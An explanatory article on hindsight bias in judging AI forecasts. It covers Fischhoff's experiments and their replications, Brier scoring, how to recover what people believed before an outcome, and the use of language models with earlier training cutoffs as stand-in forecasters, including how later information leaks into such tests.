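# Hindsight bias in forecasting AI breakthroughs: self-driving cars, language models and how to correct for it

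## Hindsight bias, and how a forecast is scored

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overstate how likely an outcome looked beforehand, once people know it happened. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s and have found it in medical diagnosis, elections, court cases, business start-ups and sport. It is a particular problem for people who work with forecasts about artificial intelligence, because the natural way to judge a forecaster is to look back at past forecasts after the outcomes are known, which is when the bias occurs.

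AI has produced two large forecasting misses, in opposite directions. Driverless cars came later, and to fewer places, than the companies building them had said. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came earlier than expected. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated how fast models would improve on MATH and MMLU, two sets of test questions for AI. Today it sounds obvious that city streets were too messy for a robot driver, and that more data and computing power would make language models better. But if the cars had come early and the language models late, equally good explanations would have been available.

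### What the term covers

Suppose a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the voter looks back and puts Obama's chances in August at 80% or more, even though the evidence available in August hasn't changed. The example comes from *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field that by then had more than 800 papers.

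Roese and Vohs split the bias into three parts:

- **Memory distortion** is getting one's own earlier forecast wrong ("I said it would happen"). Anyone who has the original forecast in writing can measure it exactly.
- **Inevitability** is a belief about the world: given the circumstances, nothing else could have happened.
- **Foreseeability** is a belief about oneself, that one knew, or could have known, what was coming.

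A person can show one form of hindsight bias without the others. An investor may believe a crash was inevitable and still admit that they didn't expect it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which people's memories of what they had expected shifted toward the outcome after they learned it, while their ratings of how inevitable and how foreseeable it was fell. So a person who says that nobody could have predicted ChatGPT may still misremember what they expected.

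Outcome bias, which is often confused with hindsight bias, is the habit of rating a decision by its result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people a story about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version, his physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, readers who learned that the operation succeeded rated the decision 1.81 on average, while those who learned that it failed rated it 0.45. Every reader was told the risk, so the result could affect their ratings without anyone misjudging a probability. Hindsight bias, by contrast, concerns how likely the result seemed beforehand. Calling a company foolish for betting on driverless cars purely because the bet lost is outcome bias, while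 saying that everybody knew it would lose is hindsight bias. Some researchers use the terms differently. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) lists "outcome bias" as another name for hindsight bias, but acknowledges that some authors distinguish the two.

Overconfidence is also distinct from hindsight bias. It is too much certainty in a judgment, and it can affect a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure is overconfident, even with a perfect memory of every forecast. Roese and Vohs list overconfidence as a consequence of hindsight bias, since people who think they were right all along have little reason to doubt themselves. Bernstein and colleagues also report the reverse link, that people who are overconfident in what they know show more hindsight bias.

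*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages that bias readers of the news, lists phrases that signal hindsight bias, such as "it was always clear that" and "anyone could have seen this coming". It also lists a subtler sign, quoting the early warnings but leaving out the uncertainty of the time. A writer who reports that analysts disagreed and gives each side's reasons can then say that the critics turned out right without showing hindsight bias.

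### Fischhoff's experiments

The experimental study of hindsight bias goes back to Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He wanted to know whether hearing an outcome makes it seem more likely, and whether people notice this effect on their own judgment. His paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* came out in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it in 2003.

His students read a passage of about 150 words on the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave reasons to expect different outcomes. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders had learned to fight on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four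 possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one.

The "before" group read only the passage. Four "after" groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of the four groups read a false ending. Including false endings guarded against the objection that the passage pointed to the true ending anyway and the added sentence merely helped readers see this, since that objection doesn't apply to endings that never happened.

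The answers of the English-speaking students, in groups of 20, came out like this:

| Outcome | Average probability, "before" group | Average probability, group that read it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same design with three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases), for a total of six sub-experiments and 24 reported outcomes. Students gave each outcome a higher probability when they read that it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. The British victory, the example that retellings tend to use, had the largest increase. Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome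 as having been relatively inevitable.

Fischhoff also expressed the change in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On average, reporting that an outcome had occurred multiplied its odds by 1.96. A CIA book chapter for intelligence analysts (1999) describes this as a doubling of the *probability*, which is too strong. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 25% to 40%, not to 50%. Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more a report of it multiplied its odds. Some of this pattern comes from the arithmetic, because he divided by the earlier odds, which are quite noisy with groups of 20.

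The effect is modest, as the word "creeping" suggests. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Slightly over 70% gave it a higher probability than the "before" group's average, compared with the roughly half one would expect if reading the outcome had no effect.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who did not know the result rated the relevance of the line about British officers learning caution at 4.28 on average. Those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. This is probably because the officers' hard lessons look like the turning point of the story if the British won, but only a detail if they lost.

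None of this yet proves an error. A person who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something real about mountain warfare, and Fischhoff conceded that no one can say what the correct probability of a one-off war was. So in a second experiment he asked a question with a right answer. Eighty students read the passages with their endings, and Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". If they could, their answers should have matched those of the "before" groups. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely on average, a gap he could not distinguish statistically from the original 10.8.

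That 9.2 is an average over four events, and the Gurkha passage contributed little to it. Students who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it gave that ending a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who were not told of one. For two of the other endings, the probability was lower among students trying to ignore the ending than among those not told of it. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in a group.

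In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. When the guessers knew an ending, their estimates of the points these other students had given it were 8.7 higher than those of guessers who knew no ending. Anyone who reads an old forecast and wonders how its author could have missed the obvious is in the same position as the guessers who knew an ending.

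Fischhoff offered three explanations for hindsight bias. He preferred the simplest, which is that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know into a coherent story, and reinterpret the facts to fit. This also explains why they do not notice the bias, since people make sense of things all the time and it does not feel like changing their minds. People may also reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. Or they may anchor, which means starting from a salient number and adjusting too little. Someone who knows that an event happened starts at 100% and does not come down far enough.

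Some evidence, from one small study, favors absorption over pure anchoring. Kreis (2021), in a conference poster, had people estimate the populations of countries. Some then saw figures they could learn from, and others saw the same figures in a form they could learn nothing from. The second group showed no hindsight bias, although the figures should have been equally effective as anchors. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded from three decades of research that no single theory covers all the findings, probably because several processes are at work.

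If the absorption account is right, the bias should be strongest where a good explanation is available. Bernstein and colleagues describe a test in which people read about a fictional battle, learned who had won, and judged how likely that result would look to someone who did not know it. Readers showed the bias if they also learned that the winners had better discipline, but not if they got an irrelevant detail about the winners. When the *less* disciplined side won, the bias reversed, and people judged that an outsider would have expected the other result. Roese and Vohs make a similar point about surprises in general. A surprising outcome can strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that makes it no longer surprising. People now have such explanations for what happened with driverless cars and language models.

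### Remembering one's own forecast

Nobody in the 1975 experiments had made a real forecast beforehand. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people who had, using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), students in Jerusalem and Beersheba gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, for instance that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, or that the Americans and the Soviets would agree on a joint space programme. They did not know that anyone would ask again. Between two weeks and several months after a trip, they had to fill in the same questionnaire with the same probabilities as before, or, where they could not remember, with those they would have given. Then they marked which events they thought had happened.

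About three-quarters of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The distortion was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, hardly more than chance, and that share fell with time. The CIA chapter reports that the bias grew with time for both kinds of event, but the original figures show this only for events people believed had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that non-events make less of an impression, and that observers noted these particular trips more for what failed to come of them. If the asymmetry is general, people may remember forecasts of an AI breakthrough, which has a date, differently from forecasts of something that never happened, such as a driverless taxi service that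 failed to appear in some city.

The shift was substantial. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted two lines to the median remembered probability at each level of the original forecast, one for events that people believed had happened and one for events they believed had not. On the first line, the remembered probability was about 54 plus 0.37 times the original, in percentage points, so an original 20% corresponds to a remembered 61%. On the second, 20% corresponds to 20%. Some of the medians are based on five answers or fewer, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the gap between the lines is wide.

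### How solid the effect is

Groups of 20 students in the 1970s are limited evidence, and classic findings from that period have a mixed record when repeated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the entry for the 1975 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures.

The successful replication is the largest of the three. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) used 890 participants to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. At 0.60, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than roughly 73% of the people who do not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

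Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome. Pooling all their comparisons gave *d* = 0.12. This is a real failure to replicate, because the study should have detected an effect of 0.60 unless its design left very few people in each group. The interval printed around the 0.12 runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. The atlas's other failed replication, Pinto (2024), also repeated the 1975 work while looking for a link with symptoms of depression, and its result is worded almost identically. The two may describe the same data, so it would be rash to count them as independent failures.

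Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, put the typical effect between these extremes. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 252 effects from 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome scores higher than about 65% of those who don't. A more recent study, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found a similar effect (*d* = 0.36) when 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task. Their memories had shifted toward how well they actually did.

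Guilbault and colleagues found more hindsight bias with almanac questions (the height of a tower, the length of a river) than with real events, and more with neutral outcomes than with good or bad ones. Retrospectives on AI concern real events, and few of the people writing them are neutral about the outcome, so both findings suggest a bias smaller than the average effect. But explanations for what happened in AI are easy to find, which should increase the bias. Nobody seems to have a firm basis for saying which influence is stronger.

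People can correct for hindsight bias to some extent. In the experiment behind *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an outcome with hindsight and gave it 59% on average. When they were next asked to judge it as if in foresight, they gave it 49%, a correction about as large as the classic bias. Answering both questions may make the difference visible to them, since Fischhoff's students answered only one. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports no discernible effect from simple warnings, but suggests that helping people reconstruct their earlier view might work.

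Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, tested the common belief that scientists who register their predictions before collecting data are less likely to find their results unsurprising afterwards. Among 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, registration had no relation to how expected they said their results felt (a correlation of −0.01). Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes the study's conclusion that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. These self-reports don't bear on the narrower use of a written forecast, which is to show what was predicted.

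Hindsight bias seems to be real but modest on average, and its size varies. It may hardly matter for a single judgment. It matters more when every retrospective on the same event is biased in the same direction, because averaging them will not remove the shared error.

### Scoring a forecast

The defence against hindsight bias is to compare what a forecaster said with what happened, using numbers fixed in advance. The CIA chapter gives two conditions for this. The forecaster must give a figure, such as a 75% chance, rather than a word like "probable", and it must be unambiguous whether the event took place. Its author wanted to test analysts' memories of their own estimates, but found that CIA estimates seldom met either condition.

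Resolution criteria are the rules that settle whether a forecast event took place. "Self-driving cars will be here by 2020" has none. A believer can point to a test vehicle, a sceptic can point out that people don't have self-driving cars at home, and both can claim to have been right. "By 31 December 2020 a company will sell rides to the public in at least five American cities, in cars with no human inside who can take over" leaves much less room for dispute. Forecasters have to set the criteria before the outcome, since people who know the outcome tend to pick the reading that suits their memory.

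With enough such forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated, because an event given a 20% chance may happen even if 20% was the right probability. Fischhoff and Beyth checked their students' calibration in this way. The original forecasts were well calibrated except at the bottom of the scale, where students later reported that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given 5%. These surprises were mostly absent from the remembered forecasts, in which hardly any event with a probability under 30% had happened, so students who graded themselves from memory would have missed their one serious weakness.

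Calibration is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

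(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Certainty scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. The rain forecaster averages 0.21, while one who called every day correctly with full confidence would have 0. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure, so scores from different places need checking before anyone compares them.)

Squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose the event's real chance is *q*. It then happens with probability *q* and scores (1 − *p*)², or fails to happen with probability 1 − *q* and scores *p*². The long-run average is

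*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore score best over time by stating what they really believe, without exaggerating their confidence or being overly cautious.

Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 20% chance and it happened. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is poor. If the forecaster honestly misremembers the forecast as 60%, the score appears to be (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, three-quarters lower. The line from the Nixon study gives a shift of about this size. With the average shift of 10.8 points from Fischhoff's first experiment, the forecaster would remember about 31% and the score would appear to be 0.48, a quarter lower than the real one.

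The remembered 60% looks like the better forecast, but whether it would have been one depends on what the event's chances really were. If 20% was right, the comparison runs as follows:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Long-run average when the real chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Over many such events, the forecaster who says 60% does twice as badly. A reader cannot tell from one outcome which row a forecaster belongs in, and a reader who knows that the event happened will tend to choose the lower row.

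Hindsight bias improves the scores of people who grade their own forecasts from memory, but it makes people whose forecasts were written down look worse. A reader who now thinks the event was 60% likely all along will take a recorded 20% for incompetence. The CIA chapter describes both effects among the agency's analysts, who overrate their past estimates, and its overseers, who judge the analysts too harshly when they investigate intelligence failures.

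Knowledge of the outcome can distort a forecasting score even when no human memory is involved. Developers often test AI forecasting systems on questions about past events while letting them search the web, where a page written after the event may reveal the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, estimates that about 1.65% of search results contain some leak of this kind. The leaks made no material difference in its tests, but in the extreme case they can make a system with no skill appear skilled.

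A false score harms later planning. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a person who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and later remembers having said 50%. The person resolves to be doubly prepared next time for anything that looks 50% likely. But the next surprise will look 30% likely, as this one did, so the person will be just as unprepared.

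## Recovering what was believed before the outcome

The best evidence of what people expected of AI in 2019 dates from 2019, because memories have since drifted toward what happened. From most to least trustworthy, the types of evidence are dated probabilities with resolution criteria, bets with odds, surveys, dated public statements and recollection. They are ranked by how hard it is for a reader who knows the outcome to reinterpret them to fit it.

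### What each kind of record is worth

A dated probability with resolution criteria leaves very little room to misremember what was believed. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) later assessed their accuracy and bias. But few such questions exist for any given year, and they cover what forecasters like to forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the betting site Polymarket leans toward cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold, another forecasting site, has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. There may well be no 2019 forecast of whether a chatbot would reach a hundred million users.

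Contest forecasts may also differ from what the contestants believed. Honest probabilities give the best Brier score on average, but a prize for first place rewards taking risks. Suppose many questions depend on an election that looks like a coin toss. A contestant who answers all of them as if one candidate had already won has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of first place than someone who gives honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring the answers to maximize the chance of winning.

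A bet shows that people believed something enough to risk money on it, but it only puts a limit on their probabilities. If Ann stakes $100 that an event will happen and Bob stakes $300 that it won't, Ann presumably puts the chance at 25% or more, which could mean 30% or 90%, and Bob puts it at 25% or less. Collections of predictions may also include only one side of a bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. According to *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, one collection recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no".

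Surveys reach people who would never volunteer a forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys, from 1972 onward, on when human-level AI will arrive. But people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to go into AI research, so AI Impacts expects researchers' dates to be too early. Answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey's date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task also differed by more than sixty years from its date for every occupation, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks.

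Dated public statements are more plentiful. By 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality. A common mistake is to treat a goal as a forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, cites this as a sign of early optimism, but the goal doesn't show how likely McCarthy thought success was, and the account is Moravec's, written 25 years later.

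Other statements are often quoted without their context. Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI. But in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. He still might have, because he was writing about *comparative* advantage, and people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them.

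Past statements are most useful when one person made several, because comparing them can show how far a forecast slipped. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed 1978 for machines that could improve on their own design, and by 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

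Recollection is the weakest evidence of a past forecast, even when it comes from the forecaster. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald"). In an interview published in 1997, Minsky remembered agreeing with McCarthy that it would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so it may be a later view. Minsky's published statement from 1967 is better evidence. He wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

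Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to check his belief that Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong about when powerful AI would arrive. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took an early arrival seriously but wanted to keep this confidential. The commenter named neither the speakers nor the event, so readers cannot check the account.

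Accounts written after the event are also subject to hindsight bias. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) describes this bias in Wikipedia articles. A current article on why a breakthrough happened is therefore poor evidence of what people expected, but a version saved before the breakthrough shows what had been written by that date.

### Why the striking predictions mislead

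A set of striking quotations can give a false picture of what most researchers believed, even if every quotation is accurate. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The famous predictions from the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, suggest that AI researchers of the time generally expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. The early enthusiasm had begun to cool by 1972, so the survey doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

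Early dates are also more likely to be recorded. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five have no reason to. Someone collecting predictions from these books would find a median in the 2020s, while the median for all ten people is around 2050. The real bias seems smaller. AI Impacts roughly compared surveys with voluntary statements by similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates up to two decades later. It estimates that the overall bias in the median is less than a decade.

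Collections of predictions can also depend on a few vocal groups. In one that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Picking out the people who were right once the outcome is known can exaggerate their foresight. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews looks back at people who staked their careers on AI when Matthews thought this a bad bet. Matthews admits the mistake rather than misremembering the earlier view. But the people in the story, who include a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, are well known partly because AI succeeded. Judging whether they had unusual foresight would also require knowing about people who were just as confident in some other technology and whom nobody writes about now.

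### Learning from an outcome without changing the old forecast

An outcome should change what people expect next, but hindsight bias occurs when the outcome also changes what they say they expected before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, expresses this distinction mathematically.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster wonders whether an AI model will pass a certain hard exam by 2023. The forecaster gives 30% to the view that AI progress continues and 70% to the view that it reaches a plateau. If progress continues, a model has an 80% chance of passing. On a plateau, the chance is 5%. The forecast is the average of these two chances, weighted by how likely each view is:

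0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.035 = 0.275

So the forecaster says 27.5%. In 2023 a model passes. Of the 27.5 percentage points that the forecaster had given to a pass, 24 came from "progress continues", so its new probability is

0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87

"Plateau" drops to about 13%. Now someone asks about another exam of the same kind, for which each view gives the same chances as before:

0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.05 ≈ 0.70

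(This assumes that, once we know which view is right, the first result tells us nothing more about the next exam.)

Moving from 27.5% to 70% is sound learning. Reporting the 70% as one's view in 2020 is hindsight bias.

A forecaster can reasonably start at 27.5% and end up at 70%. In 2020 the forecaster had a 27.5% chance of moving up to 70% and a 72.5% chance of moving down to about 11%, because if every model had failed, the probability of "progress continues" would have fallen to about 8%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible forecasts for the next exam average about 27.5%, so the forecaster had no reason to move in advance. The original forecast could still have been poor if the evidence available in 2020 supported giving more than 30% to continued progress.

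An outcome changes the forecast more when the two views assign it very different probabilities. If a model had a 40% chance of passing even on a plateau, the forecast would start at 52% and rise only to 58% after a pass.

### How learning gets into memory

People find it hard to keep a new forecast apart from an old one, and learning seems to be part of the reason. According to one theory, people who cannot remember an old estimate work it out again using what they know now, which makes the "remembered" estimate more accurate than the original was.

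Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, tested this with the populations of countries. Participants made estimates, saw some information, tried to recall their estimates, and then estimated the populations of new countries. What they saw in between differed from group to group. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, repeated the experiment with 300 people and a more familiar subject, the sugar content of foods. Both studies found the same pattern:

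| What the group saw | Did recalled estimates shift toward the truth? | Did estimates for new items improve? |
|---|---|---|
| True values for the items they had estimated | Yes | Yes |
| True values for other items of the same kind | Yes | Yes |
| The same numbers as the top group, labelled as something unrelated | No | No |
| No figures | No | No |

The unrelated labels were film budgets in the population study and the longitudes of European cities in the sugar study. People who saw values for other items misremembered their estimates for countries or foods whose true values they had never been given.

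Updating cannot fully explain the bias in recalled estimates. Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, points out that in both studies this bias was smaller than the improvement in new estimates. If people had just re-estimated using their new knowledge, the two should have been about equal. Kreis suggests that people may also have considered how accurate their first estimates were likely to have been.

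The participants learned about countries and food despite the bias. Kreis thinks that hindsight bias can still do harm when people need to learn from the difference between their earlier judgment and the outcome, and forecasters need to see this difference most of all. Writing down one's assumptions before getting the answer might help, though Kreis notes that nobody has yet tested this for estimates of quantities.

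These experiments used quantities, so the result may not fully apply to the probabilities of events. If it does, withholding a benchmark's results from someone who has followed AI closely since 2020 would not be enough to ensure that they remember an old forecast about it accurately.

### Asking a language model with an earlier cutoff

People cannot forget how an event turned out, but a language model whose knowledge cutoff comes before the event has no training data about it. Researchers can ask such a model how likely the event is and use the answer as a stand-in for the forecast of a well-read person of the period. The answer is a new forecast based on old text, not a record of what anyone believed, but it could still help where nobody asked the question at the time.

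Telling a current model to ignore what it knows is not good enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models did better on questions whose answers came before their cutoffs than on questions whose answers came after, and the instruction closed 48% of this gap. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble ignoring an ending they had read.

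Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Among models trained to reason step by step, 98.8% of the reasoning texts did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. Li and colleagues also checked whether the later questions were simply harder. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had later training data, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose training data ended in September 2024. On questions whose answers neither model could know, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

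A real cutoff avoids this problem, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information can still get in. One is web search, because the filters meant to exclude pages from after a certain date are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked about 390 questions on two search engines in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff date. For 41% and 55%, at least one page gave the answer outright.

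Some of these pages had changed since their publication. A database of missile launches dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. An old article about North Korea had a sidebar with a headline about a recent missile test. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which gave away the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024. El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast the answers to 93 questions from 2025. With pages judged free of leaks, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than if it had always said 50%. With the pages that leaked most, the score improved to 0.11. The same model had judged which pages leaked, so if it misread a page, the error may have affected both that judgment and the forecast.

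About a third of the pages from Google contained some later information, though it often had no bearing on the answer. That is far more than the *AIA Forecaster* report estimated, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Removing every page with later information would not fully solve the problem, because search engines also rank old pages by what matters today. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

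The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that works out that it is 2025 and that the researcher already has the answer can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts of this sort in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set and at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are worse, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have asked beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. A list of AI breakthroughs that someone draws up after they have happened has the same problem.

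Cutoff dates are uncertain. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible meeting. They recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

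A model can also be less up to date than its cutoff suggests. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to infer the year that each of 13 models treats as the present. The inferred year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and for several models it was a year or two too early.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model may copy human forecasts from its training data. This is a serious problem for testing the model's skill, but a smaller one for recovering past beliefs, because a copied market price at least reflects what people believed. Even so, the original price is a better record than the model's copy of it.

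The cleanest approach is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. It assigns lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, while a modern model's probabilities vary little with the date of the event. *Introducing talkie* reports a similar drop for a larger model trained on text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* notes that leaks are still possible, since a book from 1925 may contain later additions.

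Neither model is useful for AI forecasts from the 2010s or 2020s. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data ends in September 2020, could produce forecasts based only on information from before ChatGPT. But it is far weaker than current models, so a bad forecast might only reflect its limited ability.

### A test on scientific advances

The largest test of this kind on scientific progress is CUSP, which Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It covers 4,760 advances in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from leading journals and lists of prominent AI papers. For each advance, the researchers wrote up to four kinds of question: whether it would happen by a given date, which of several methods would achieve it, how someone might achieve it, and when it would appear. They tested six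 models, all since overtaken by newer ones, on advances that came after each model's cutoff.

The models were good at picking the method. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All six models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they predicted whether an advance would happen. They also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that came out in December 2025.

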